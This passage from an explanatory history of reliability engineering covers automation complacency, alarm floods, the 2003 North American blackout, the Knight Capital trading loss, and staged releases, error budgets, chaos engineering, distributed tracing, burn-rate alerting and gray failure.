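Reliable automation causes a different problem, known as complacency. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some subjects the system's reliability stayed constant at a high or low level, while for others it alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, subjects in the constant-reliability group were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions the system missed.

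When monitoring was their only task, people did it very well, however reliable the automation was. So part of the problem is being busy. A person with two other tasks looks away from the one that seems to need no attention, which is sensible most of the time. Giving the supervisor nothing else to do may not be enough, because Mackworth's subjects also had nothing else to do, and they got worse. Half-hour sessions can't show whether good monitoring would last through an eight-hour shift.

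### Alarm floods

People are poor at monitoring, so plants depend on alarms. On older control panels, each alarm needed its own lamp and wiring. Software let engineers add alarms at almost no cost, and they added thousands. A single fault can set off hundreds of them, because measurements downstream of the fault also leave their normal range.

On July 24, 1994, two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. A valve had stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up until a pipe broke.

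Industry responded with limits on the number of alarms per operator. The best known are in EEMUA 191, a guide that a British association of equipment users published in 1999, and ISA-18.2, a 2009 standard from the International Society of Automation. Their main figures are roughly these:

| Measure, for one operator | Figure |
|---|---|
| Acceptable average | 1 alarm every 10 minutes, or about 150 a day |
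| Most that an operator can manage | 2 alarms every 10 minutes, or about 300 a day |
| Alarm flood | More than 10 alarms in 10 minutes |
| Time spent in floods | Less than 1% |
| Split by priority | 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high |

The two operators at Milford Haven were together receiving alarms at 25 times the flood threshold for one operator. A separate threshold for floods is needed because a plant could meet the daily average with 23 quiet hours and one hour in which alarms arrive faster than operators can handle them.

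Plants meet these limits mainly by deleting alarms that don't require anyone to act and suppressing those that follow automatically from another alarm. If a pump stops, for example, the operator doesn't need a separate low-flow alarm for each pipe it feeds. But a suppression rule written for one situation may hide an alarm that matters in another. The limits also cap only the number of alarms, so a control room that received none at all would still meet them.

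### August 14, 2003

At 14:14 on August 14, 2003, the alarm software stalled in the Ohio control room of the electricity company FirstEnergy. It was stuck processing one alarm while new data piled up. The operators' screens did not show the failure. The rest of the control system kept collecting accurate readings and sending them to neighbouring companies.

The fault was in software with four million lines of code, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). General Electric, which made the software, eventually found that two processes could change the same data at the same time, a timing error like the one in the Therac-25.

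At 14:41 the computer running the alarm software failed. Everything on it, including the stalled program, moved automatically to a backup computer, which failed 13 minutes later. Each failure sent a page to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who did not tell the operators. The staff restarted the main computer, and by 15:08 their checks showed every expected program running. They thought they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. At times, screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took as long as 59 seconds. Paper charts on the wall kept scrolling, but the pens drew a flat line at the last value they had received.

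Meanwhile FirstEnergy was losing its main power lines to overgrown trees. One touched a tree and shut off at 15:05, while carrying only 44% of its rated load. Two more shut off at 15:32 and 15:41, at 88% and 93% of their rated loads. Each loss pushed more power onto the lines that remained.

People outside the company reported signs of trouble to the operators. At 14:32 American Electric Power, a neighbouring company, called to say that a line it shared with FirstEnergy had cut out and come back. When it called again at 15:19, a FirstEnergy operator answered that he had received no alarms and saw no problem. A nuclear plant reported voltage spikes, but the operators thought the trouble was on someone else's system. One of them told the computer staff "I think we've got something seriously sick" at 15:42, 88 minutes after the alarms stopped.

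The operators had reason to doubt that the absence of alarms meant all was well. The alarm software had failed before, and one of them told investigators afterwards that this was not unusual. But their screens looked normal, and the telephone call they received was vague and concerned a line that had already returned to service. Human reviewers of AI agents can dismiss a correct warning in the same way.

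A regional coordinator, MISO, was supposed to provide a second check on the grid. *How and Why the Blackout Began*, a chapter of the investigators' interim report, explains why it didn't. MISO had software that estimated the state of the grid every five minutes. Shortly after noon, an analyst switched off the automatic schedule to correct a data error. He corrected it by 13:07 but forgot to switch the schedule back on and went to lunch. His colleagues discovered this at about 14:40, but by then the software had wrong information about another line. It was not fully working again until 16:04.

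Two minutes later, the last large line into northern Ohio from the east shut off. Its protective relay, which disconnects the line when it detects a short circuit, had registered the extreme load and low voltage as a distant short circuit, although this line hadn't touched a tree. Relays on other lines reacted in the same way, and the failure spread through Michigan, Ontario and New York. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The blackout affected about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Some had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

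The investigators calculated that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that last line failed. The blackout cut off about 40 times as much. FirstEnergy had no system to cut demand automatically, and its operators did not know they needed to. Trees, a stalled program and a setting that someone forgot to restore led to the blackout, and no attacker was involved.

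### Watchdogs and heartbeats

Bainbridge had written that operators might need "alarms on alarms". FirstEnergy's system could have warned that its alarms had failed, but nobody had set it up to do so. Engineers have two standard devices for detecting this kind of failure.

A watchdog timer is a counter, preferably on separate hardware, that restarts a program when it hangs:

1. The timer starts at, say, two seconds and counts down.
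2. The program sets it back to two seconds each time it finishes a round of work.
3. If the program hangs, nothing resets the timer and it reaches zero.
4. The timer then restarts the computer or puts the equipment into a safe state.

A heartbeat does a similar job between machines. A program sends a short message every ten seconds to a receiver on another computer. If three messages in a row fail to arrive, the receiver alerts a person, so the alert comes within about 30 seconds of the failure. Waiting for three avoids a false alarm each time the network drops one message. The alert depends on a missing signal, so it works even if the sender has lost power.

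Both devices detect a program that has stopped, but a program can be running and still be wrong. If a separate routine resets the watchdog, that routine may keep doing so after the main program hangs. Engineers can avoid this by allowing a reset only after every essential task reports that it has finished. Even then, a program that finishes its tasks on time but produces wrong answers will keep resetting the watchdog.

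A restart may not help either. FirstEnergy's alarms stayed frozen after the 15:08 restart, even though the staff checked and found every program running. A heartbeat that showed only that the programs were running would have resumed and made the staff more confident. The fault cleared only after the whole control system was shut down and restarted early the next morning.

A missing heartbeat can also be misleading, because a network failure looks the same to the receiver as a crashed program. If a backup controller takes over while the original is still working, both may send commands to the same equipment. The receiver can fail too, so something has to monitor it.

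A better check for FirstEnergy would have tested whether alarms reached the operator. For example, a dummy switch could open every minute, and a separate clock on the wall could show how long ago its alarm last reached the screen. By 14:16 the clock would have shown that something was wrong. Printing the age of each reading beside it would have shown that the flat lines on the charts were old data. But a test alarm checks only the route it travels, so it would not detect that another alarm was set to go off at the wrong voltage.

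### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. He had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In Strauch's summary of his explanation, the plant was so complex that operators did not know how its parts could interact, and so tightly coupled that a small error could spread into an accident. Perrow thought extra safety devices could make this worse by adding interactions. He also saw a contradiction in managing such systems, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

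Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, looked instead at organisations that ran dangerous systems with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed these records to constant training, overlapping checks, open reporting of mistakes, and authority that moves to whoever knows most about the problem. On a carrier's deck, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. This shifting authority is also a reply to Perrow's contradiction, since the same crew can follow strict orders in routine work and improvise in an emergency.

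The 2003 blackout seems to have started for the reasons the Berkeley group would give, but its spread fits Perrow's account better. FirstEnergy's operators had no simulator training, kept separate handwritten logs and rarely shared what they heard on the telephone. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report of the industry's reliability council, blamed the decisions of people and organisations and called the causes preventable. Trimming trees, for example, doesn't require any insight into complex interactions. Once the cascade had begun, however, nobody could stop it, and relays that were working correctly carried it across the region.

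Judging afterwards that an accident was preventable proves little, because a different decision would have stopped almost any accident. A good record is also weak evidence of safety. A plant that has run for 30 years without a major accident could still have a true rate as high as one every ten years, since a plant with that rate has about a 5% chance of going 30 years without one. The Berkeley researchers also chose organisations that already had good records, and some may have been lucky.

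A fairer test would be to choose many organisations by how complex and tightly coupled their systems are, before looking at their accidents, and follow them for decades. Perrow would be wrong if good practices brought the accident rate in complex, tightly coupled systems down to that of simpler ones, and right if the rate stopped falling however much the practices improved, or if it rose as companies added safeguards.

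Near misses are more common than accidents, so studying them could give an answer sooner. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan described a long series of near misses in the US nuclear weapons system, some involving the safety devices themselves. He largely sided with Perrow. A defender of the Berkeley view could argue that catching errors in time is what a reliable organisation does. To decide between the two views, investigators would need to know how each near miss ended, and whether the person who caught it was looking for that kind of problem or noticed it by chance.

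## 2003 to 2016: Releasing changes without breaking the live system

On August 1, 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a software release had missed one of eight servers. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The accident took 45 minutes, whereas FirstEnergy's operators had almost two hours between the failure of their alarms and the collapse of the grid. The most detailed account of the Knight accident is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, settled its case against the firm.

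### One server out of eight

Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's program. After that change, Power Peg would not stop sending child orders once the customer's order was filled, but nobody discovered the fault because Knight did not retest the function.

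In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code to take part. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg. To switch it on, Knight reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. Setting the flag to "yes" would therefore still switch on Power Peg on any server that had the old code.

Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed the eighth server. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required one to.

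On August 1 the first orders for the programme arrived before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an hour and a half before the opening, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for customers' orders that had already been filled. Knight made over four million trades from 212 customer orders, about 19,000 for each order. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others.

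### Why nobody stopped it

Senior staff noticed the positions as soon as the market opened. The trades were collecting in an account for those that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second.

Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also lagged when trading was heavy. The account mixed trades from several sources, which made it hard to see where new ones came from.

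Technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Going back to the previous version is the normal response to a bad release, but this previous version contained Power Peg. Orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so the seven servers began running Power Peg, as the eighth already was.

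### What would have broken the chain

The SEC thought a simple double-check could have found the missed server. Google's chapter *Canarying Releases* recommends automating installation. This avoids the human error of skipping a server on the list, but the list may be incomplete, so it is safer to check the result separately. For example, each server could report a fingerprint calculated from its installed files, and the firm could hold back orders for the new programme until all eight fingerprints matched.

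jrvarma.in's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a 2013 blog post by the finance professor Jayanth Varma, treats the missed server as perhaps the least serious of three errors. The others were leaving unused code on the servers in 2003 and failing to retest it in 2005, which Varma considers the worst. This seems right, but the reused flag belongs on the list too. If the new code had had its own flag, the eighth server would probably have ignored it, and the firm would have had a few badly handled orders. Deleting Power Peg in an earlier release, well before anyone reused its flag, would also have prevented the accident.

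Knight did install the code in stages, but the exchange's programme didn't start until August 1, so the first servers presumably had no such orders to process. A staged rollout, which releases a change to a small share of the system first, only helps if that share handles real work while someone watches the results. The old and new versions must also run safely side by side, both during a staged rollout and during a rollback, which returns the system to the old version. The reused flag made both dangerous. If Knight had rehearsed the rollback on a test server with one flagged order, it would have seen Power Peg start.

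Engineers can make rollback quick by keeping two complete copies of a system and installing the new version on the idle one. They then switch traffic to that copy, and can switch it back by reversing one setting. Google calls this a blue/green deployment and notes that it needs twice the resources. This method wouldn't have helped Knight unless the setting also changed what the flag meant.

Hard limits would have worked even if nobody had foreseen any of this. A small, separate program between the router and the exchanges could have enforced one rule for each customer's order:

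shares traded + shares in orders still open ≤ shares the customer asked for

Open orders have to count toward the limit, because thousands more can go out before the first trades are reported back. Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS, its order router, but didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Its price cap didn't apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, including these 212.

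Varma disputes that the router needed its own checks. He compares the idea to making every routine in a program ask for the user's password again. But a password stays the same as it passes between routines, whereas SMARS created new orders that had not been through the earlier checks.

A firm-wide limit on total positions would have been a cruder safeguard. Even a generous limit is useful against a runaway program, though firms worry that such limits will stop legitimate trading on a busy day. At the average pace at which Knight built up its positions, a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. If Knight had lost the same share of that position as it did of its actual one, the loss would have been about $7 million.

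Knight's technicians also had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. SMARS handled at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares, so disconnecting it would have held up customers' orders. A technician searching for a bug is poorly placed to make that decision, but a firm can make it in advance by naming one person on each shift who may stop the system, writing down the conditions for doing so and practising the shutdown. Assuming a steady pace of trading, disconnecting SMARS five minutes after the opening would have prevented nearly 90% of the trades.

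### The Market Access Rule

The law already required Knight to have limits of this kind. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), usually known as the Market Access Rule, requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange to have controls that prevent orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits, orders with the wrong price or size, and apparent duplicates. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Most of the rule applied from July 2011.

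Knight's staff had assessed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. But the staff had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday. Knight changed the system involved and added a checklist item, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

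The SEC read the rule as requiring controls at the last point before an order reaches the market. A tool like PMON, which relied on a person to notice a problem and act, did not meet the requirement. The SEC also found violations in the way Knight released software, kept unused code and responded to incidents. Knight paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

WilmerHale's client note, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, pointed out that the SEC had never issued formal guidance on the rule. The case was also the SEC's first under the rule, and some of the findings about software resembled a separate regulation that the SEC had proposed that March but not yet adopted. Varma objected that the two worst errors, in 2003 and 2005, came before the rule existed. These are fair complaints about the software findings, but they don't affect the finding on capital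 limits, because the rule plainly required a limit that could block orders and Knight didn't have one.

### The arithmetic of a first stage

Engineers often call the first stage of a rollout a canary, after the birds that miners used to detect gas. In this stage, engineers send a small share of real traffic to the new version and compare it with the old one. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. This protects most users but makes the fault hard to see on a graph of the whole service, so engineers need to measure each version separately.

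Whether a fault appears at all depends on how common it is and how many requests go through the stage. If a fault affects a share *p* of requests at random, and *n* requests pass through:

chance that it appears at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a first stage of 10,000 requests:

| Fault affects | Failures expected | Chance that it appears | Requests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 request in 1,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 3,000 |
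| 1 request in 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 request in 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 300,000 |

The stage is almost certain to reveal the first fault, but it misses the last one about 90% of the time. If missed, that last fault would cause a service with 100 million requests a day to fail a thousand of them every day.

Someone also has to notice the fault. Suppose the old version already fails one request in 1,000 for reasons such as dropped connections, and a fault in the new version makes another one in 1,000 fail. If each version handles 10,000 requests, the new one will fail about 20 and the old one about ten. But a gap of ten or more also appears by chance in roughly one out of 60 releases that have no new fault. A company that releases hundreds of changes a day would get several false alarms a day from this measurement alone.

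Checking results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. A test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when checked once will do so far more often if someone checks it every hour for a week and stops at the first bad result. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix uses tests that keep the total chance of a false alarm under a set limit however often anyone looks. These tests need stronger evidence at each look to raise an alarm.

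Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, use a similar method at Uber. In their example, the new version goes to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users, with one day for each stage. They found that the basic test gave too many false alarms because it treated every session as independent, even though one person may have many sessions. Correcting for this brought false alarms below 5%. In one of their schedules, they also set how large a change the test must be able to detect, and base each increase on having enough data to detect it. Without enough data, the lack of an alert may just mean that the sample was too small.

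### Faults that stages miss

Some faults appear only when every server has the new version. Suppose a database is running at 60% of its capacity, and a new release makes twice as many database queries for each request. With 5% of traffic on the new version, the database runs at 63%. At 20% it runs at 72%, and at 50% it runs at 90%. All of these stages may look healthy, but at 100% the load reaches 120% of capacity and the database fails. The old version shares the database, so it slows down as well, and a comparison between the two versions may show no difference. Google therefore advises checking against fixed targets too. Engineers could also catch this fault by counting queries per request.

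A release late at night may not reveal a fault that appears only under heavy load. A one-hour stage can't test a job that takes six hours, and it probably won't reveal that a program slowly uses up its memory over two weeks.

Delayed faults are also harder to reverse. In a worked example from Google Cloud, engineers took a week to escalate a slow rise in errors and another nine days to release fixes, which didn't work. By then they would have had to undo two weeks of daily releases.

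An article by Google engineers for USENIX, a computing association, describes a delayed fault from 2021. Google has a program that reduces the computing quota of any internal service that isn't using all of it. The program received wrong data about a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. Google held the change for several weeks so that someone could object, but didn't notify anyone that it was pending. The service kept its old quota during the wait, so the delay didn't test the change. When the new quota took effect, it caused a significant outage.

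Canaries are now common. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that CloudKitchens uses them for over 80% of its service releases, partly to prepare for more AI-written code. Canaries don't protect against changes that bypass them, as some of the updates behind the outages of 2024 to 2026 did.

### Error budgets

Google's engineers had found that most of its outages came from deploying changes, as Roth (2015) explains. Developers want to release often, and the people who keep a service running want fewer changes. An error budget is meant to settle the argument with a number. It is the share of requests that a service may fail without missing its target:

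error budget = 1 − target success rate

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a service that receives a million requests every four weeks and aims to handle 99.9% of them successfully, which leaves an error budget of 1,000 failed requests. If more fail, the team stops all releases except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service is back within its target. The chief technology officer settles any disagreement. Teams also use error budgets to set alert thresholds.

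The budget gives developers a reason to use canaries. If this service sent all its traffic to a new version that failed 20% of requests, it would use up its four-week budget in a little over three hours. With only 5% of traffic going to the new version, the budget would last almost three days.

A team can avoid a release freeze by lowering its reliability target. Google's *Embracing Risk* treats this as legitimate when the target is slowing down useful work, but also says the scheme depends on someone having the authority to stop a launch. One bad day could also stop releases for a month, which Google Cloud (2018) conceded "may not be acceptable" in practice. But if a company makes an exception every time, the error budget no longer limits its releases.

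Lorin Hochstein, an engineer who worked on reliability at Netflix, raises a deeper objection to error budgets in Surfing Complexity's *Error budgets and the legacy of Herbert Heinrich* (2021). Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, reported in 1931 that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. He concluded that preventing the small accidents would prevent the large ones. Hochstein thinks error budgets rest on the same assumption, since they mostly measure small incidents. He cites the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which went six years without an injury or incident before it exploded in 2010, and a study in which airlines with more non-fatal incidents had a lower risk of passenger deaths.

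The airline result may partly reflect better reporting at safer airlines. Hochstein also goes too far when he says that error budgets don't help reduce the risk of large incidents. Changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages, according to Thurgood, so a freeze probably prevents some large ones. But the Knight incident supports his main point. The router filled the 212 customer orders and then kept sending more orders, so a measure of successful customer orders could have looked excellent that morning.

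The Google engineers who wrote for USENIX also see a limit to the method. They say that losses that must never happen, such as privacy breaches and lost data, need "error budgets of zero".

### Breaking things on purpose

Backups and fallbacks seldom run in normal service, so Netflix tested them by deliberately causing failures. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen machines in the live service during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Once a month, Netflix also simulated the failure of a whole region of Amazon's data centres and sent that region's traffic elsewhere.

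They call the method chaos engineering, and it works much like a controlled experiment. The engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as how many people start a video each second. They predict that it will hold steady during a particular failure, cause that failure for some users, and compare those users with a control group. For example, if the service that remembers where viewers stopped watching fails, Netflix should still play videos, but from the beginning.

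*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a platform that ran such experiments automatically. It ran them only on weekdays between 9 and 5, stopped them if too many customers were affected, and limited them to 5% of traffic in any region. One experiment slowed a service's replies by about 900 milliseconds and showed that the program calling it had been set to wait too long. The waiting calls used up all the program's workers, so it had to turn new calls away. For example, a program with ten workers can make 500 calls a second if each takes 20 milliseconds, but only 11 if each takes 900.

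These experiments can hurt customers. Marcano, Mikowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution*, point out that an experiment at Uber could leave a rider stranded on the street. Uber therefore causes failures only for requests from test accounts, with an AI model operating the app. More than 180,000 tests since early 2024 have found 23 weaknesses, 12 of them serious enough to block a trip or a food order. Netflix's engineers argue that no test setting fully reproduces the live system, and Uber's engineers accept this. The two companies differ mostly in how much a failure harms customers, since a Netflix customer can usually watch something later. *Beyond Resilience* (2026) adds that in industrial control systems, any such experiment has to stay within the limits of safe operation.

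Experiments also cover only the failures that engineers can imitate. Netflix had tested what happened when one of its services returned errors, and the system coped. In a later incident, none of that service's machines appeared in the company's internal directory, a failure that the testing tool couldn't produce. Problems that affected only one brand of television were also hard to detect, because few people in an experiment owned that brand.

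Knight could have tested this by connecting SMARS, its order router, to a simulated exchange and making it ignore completed trades. SMARS would have kept sending orders, and Knight would have seen that nothing after the router could stop them. But someone would have had to suggest the test, and Knight had never considered in its reviews that the router might malfunction.

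## 2010 to 2022: From alerts to observability

Staged rollouts and deliberate failures only help if engineers can see how the live system responds. This had become difficult at Google by 2010, because a single web search could involve thousands of machines and software from dozens of teams. An engineer might know that searches were slow without knowing which services had handled them. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) reports that even Google's most experienced engineers "routinely guess wrong" about the cause of a delay. The paper describes Dapper, a system Google built to follow individual requests from machine to machine. Its records, called traces, joined metrics and logs as the third standard way to monitor a large web service.

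### One failed request

Suppose the hypothetical storage company also runs a website. At 14:07 a customer tries to download an invoice and gets an error page after two seconds. Five servers worked on the request, arranged as in the Dapper paper. The front end, which receives customers' requests, called an account server and an invoice server. The invoice server then called a tax server and a storage server.

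A metric is a number that a system measures at regular intervals, such as the share of requests that fail each minute. The company's metrics show that failures rose from 0.1% to 2% at 14:05. Metrics need little storage, because one minute's figure takes up the same space whether it covers a hundred requests or a million. They show when a problem began and how widespread it is, but not what happened to this customer. The company could keep separate figures for each customer on each server, but with 100,000 customers and five servers that would mean 500,000 figures a minute.

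A log is a program's timestamped record of individual events. The front end's log has a line with this customer's number, recording that the invoice server did not reply within 2,000 milliseconds. That explains the error page but not the delay. The invoice server's own log has thousands of lines from the same minute, with nothing to identify which ones belong to this request. A log also contains only what programmers chose to record.

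A trace links every step that the servers took to handle one request:

- Front end: gave up after 2,000 ms
  - Account server: 15 ms
  - Invoice server: 2,640 ms
    - Tax server: 20 ms
    - Storage server: 2,600 ms

The invoice server finished the invoice, but only after the front end had stopped waiting. Nearly all the delay came from the storage server. The trace doesn't show why that server was slow, so an engineer would go back to the metrics for that machine, which might show its disk taking fifty times longer than usual to read a file. The trace also can't show how many other customers had the same problem.

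### How a trace crosses machines

Dapper builds a trace in four steps:

1. The first server to receive a request gives it a trace ID, a random number that is almost certainly unique.
2. Each piece of work produces a record called a span, which holds a name, a start and end time, its own ID and the ID of the span that caused it.
3. When one server calls another, it sends the trace ID and its own span ID along with the call.
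4. A collector gathers the spans from all the machines, groups them by trace ID, and uses the parent IDs to rebuild the tree.

Google put this code into the libraries that nearly all its programs already used to communicate, so most programmers didn't have to add it themselves. The clocks on different machines differ slightly, but a server can't receive a call before the caller has sent it, which limits the error in the recorded times. To protect private data, Dapper recorded the names of calls but not their contents, unless a programmer chose to add details.

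Tracing every request slowed Google's web search by about 16% on average, so Dapper's first version recorded only one request in 1,024. The company with the failed invoice would probably have no trace of it. The chance of having at least one trace would be about 95% if the slow disk had spoiled 3,000 requests, but only 9% if it had spoiled 100. Sigelman and colleagues argue that such sparse sampling hardly matters in a busy service, where anything notable happens thousands of times. They were moving services with less traffic to higher sampling rates. An agent that deletes 20 volumes a night makes so few requests that all of them can be traced.

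The team that reviewed Google's advertisements used Dapper while rebuilding one of its services. The team found queries going to the main database that copies could have handled, and it estimated that Dapper's data helped cut delays about a hundredfold. Some of that gain presumably came from the rebuild itself.

### Alerting on what users notice

At night, these records help only if an alert wakes an engineer. Google advises sending such alerts mainly for symptoms, such as customers getting error pages, and only rarely for causes, such as a slow disk. A large service always has some broken machines, and other machines usually take over their work. Rabenstein wrote in his slides for a 2016 USENIX conference that a machine being down "happens all the time". Sending an alert for every broken machine would recreate the alarm floods of the 1990s.

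Alerting on symptoms also works for causes that nobody listed in advance, because error pages look the same whether they come from a failed disk, a bad release or a cut cable. But customers are already suffering when the alert arrives, so Google makes an exception for causes that are certain to do harm soon, such as a disk that will be full in four hours. Teams can also differ on what counts as a symptom, as when slow reads are a symptom to the database team but a cause to the website team.

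The team that ran Bigtable, one of Google's databases, once got so many alerts that nobody could keep up with them, and it often missed the problems that affected users. Its target was based on average speed, and the slowest 5% of requests made that average much worse. The team temporarily loosened the target and turned off its email alerts, which gave the engineers time to repair the underlying faults.

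### A burn-rate alert, worked through

A single failed request is a symptom too, and it would be absurd to wake someone for each one. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* (service level objectives, or reliability targets) ties alerts to the error budget, the number of failures that a service can afford. The burn rate measures how fast a service is spending that budget:

burn rate = share of requests failing ÷ share that the target allows

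At a burn rate of 1, a 30-day budget lasts exactly 30 days. Google suggests paging an engineer when the burn rate over the past hour exceeds 14.4. There are 720 hours in 30 days, so an hour at that rate spends:

14.4 × 1 ÷ 720 = 0.02, or 2% of the budget

For a service with a 99.9% target, a burn rate of 14.4 means 1.44% of requests are failing, which would use up the whole error budget in 50 hours.

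Google adds a second condition, which is that the burn rate over the past five minutes must also exceed 14.4. Suppose that 15% of requests fail for ten minutes and then the service recovers fully:

| | Past hour | Past five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the threshold | 6 minutes after the errors start | 30 seconds after they start |
| Drops below it again | 54 minutes after the errors stop | 4.5 minutes after they stop |

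With only the one-hour window, the alert would continue for most of an hour after the service had recovered, and an engineer might ignore it or miss a second fault. Half a minute of errors would wake someone if the alert used only the five-minute window, even though those errors had used less than 0.2% of the budget. An alert that requires both conditions starts after about six minutes and stops soon after the service recovers.

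A simpler rule would send an alert only after errors had stayed high for, say, ten minutes. But it would never go off for a service that failed completely for five minutes out of every ten, even though each failure used almost 12% of the month's error budget.

One pair of windows isn't enough, because a steady burn rate of 14 would use up the budget in just over two days without paging anyone. Google therefore also pages someone when the burn rate reaches 6 over six hours, and opens a ticket for the next working day if the service uses 10% of its budget in three days. Companies that sell monitoring tools have adopted the scheme, and Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* lists the same thresholds.

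The numbers need adjusting for services with little traffic or with very low or very high targets. At ten requests an hour and a 99.9% target, one failed request uses 14% of the monthly budget and pages someone. Google suggests adding artificial requests to such a service, but warns that they can keep succeeding while real users get errors. With a 90% target, a total outage has a burn rate of only 10, so the 14.4 alert never goes off. With a 99.999% target, a total outage uses the whole budget in 26 seconds, before anyone could respond.

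### What observability meant in 1960

By the end of this period, many engineers had started calling all this observability. The word comes from control theory, where Rudolf Kalman introduced it in 1960. According to IEEE's *Observability*, a system is observable if its inputs and outputs over a limited time are enough to work out its internal state. This requires that different starting states never produce the same outputs.

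A car moving at a constant speed along a straight road has a state of two numbers, its position *p* and its speed *v*. If an instrument reports the position once a second, then:

first reading = p

second reading = p + v

Subtracting the first position reading from the second gives the car's speed, so the system is observable. If the instrument reports only speed, every reading is *v*, and a car that started in Leeds gives the same readings as one that started in London at the same speed. Waiting longer won't help, because the car's position never affects the output.

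Kalman's observability is a yes-or-no property, and proving it requires equations for how the system behaves. Nobody has such equations for a website made of thousands of programs. Software engineers came to treat observability as a matter of degree and used the word for a practical ability, which ThousandEyes' *What is Observability?* describes as answering further questions about a system without releasing new code.

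### Is it a new practice?

O'Reilly's *Acting on and Debugging SLO-Based Alerts*, a chapter of the 2022 book *Observability Engineering*, recommends burn-rate alerts but calls them "independent from practicing observability". In this view, monitoring checks for predicted problems, while observability lets engineers investigate ones nobody predicted.

But Google's older chapter on monitoring already listed debugging after the fact among the reasons to monitor, and called data from inside the system essential for it. Dapper's users were also writing one-off programs in 2010 to answer new questions from old traces. Some of the people who insist that observability is new also sell tools for it. Cribl, which makes such tools, says they can answer unplanned questions even about systems that nobody set up to provide the information. That claim goes too far, because no tool can recover a volume's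 owner if no record includes it.

Google's advertising team complained that it could not quickly search all the notes in its traces. It had to write a special program or read traces one at a time. Later tools addressed this. Being able to ask ten questions in ten minutes probably changes how people investigate a fault, but the improvement looks more like better monitoring than a separate discipline.

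### Gray failure

Both kinds of tool can be wrong about whether a system is healthy. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, studied incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in which customers' programs were suffering while the system's own failure detector reported that all was well. They define gray failure by this disagreement:

| | Programs using the system see no problem | At least one program sees a problem |
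|---|---|---|
| Detector reports health | Working, perhaps with a hidden fault | Gray failure |
| Detector reports a fault | Early warning or false alarm | Crash, or another failure that both can see |

The slow disk in the invoice example is a gray failure if the storage server keeps passing its health checks. FirstEnergy's frozen alarms in 2003 also fit the definition, because the staff's checks had found nothing wrong.

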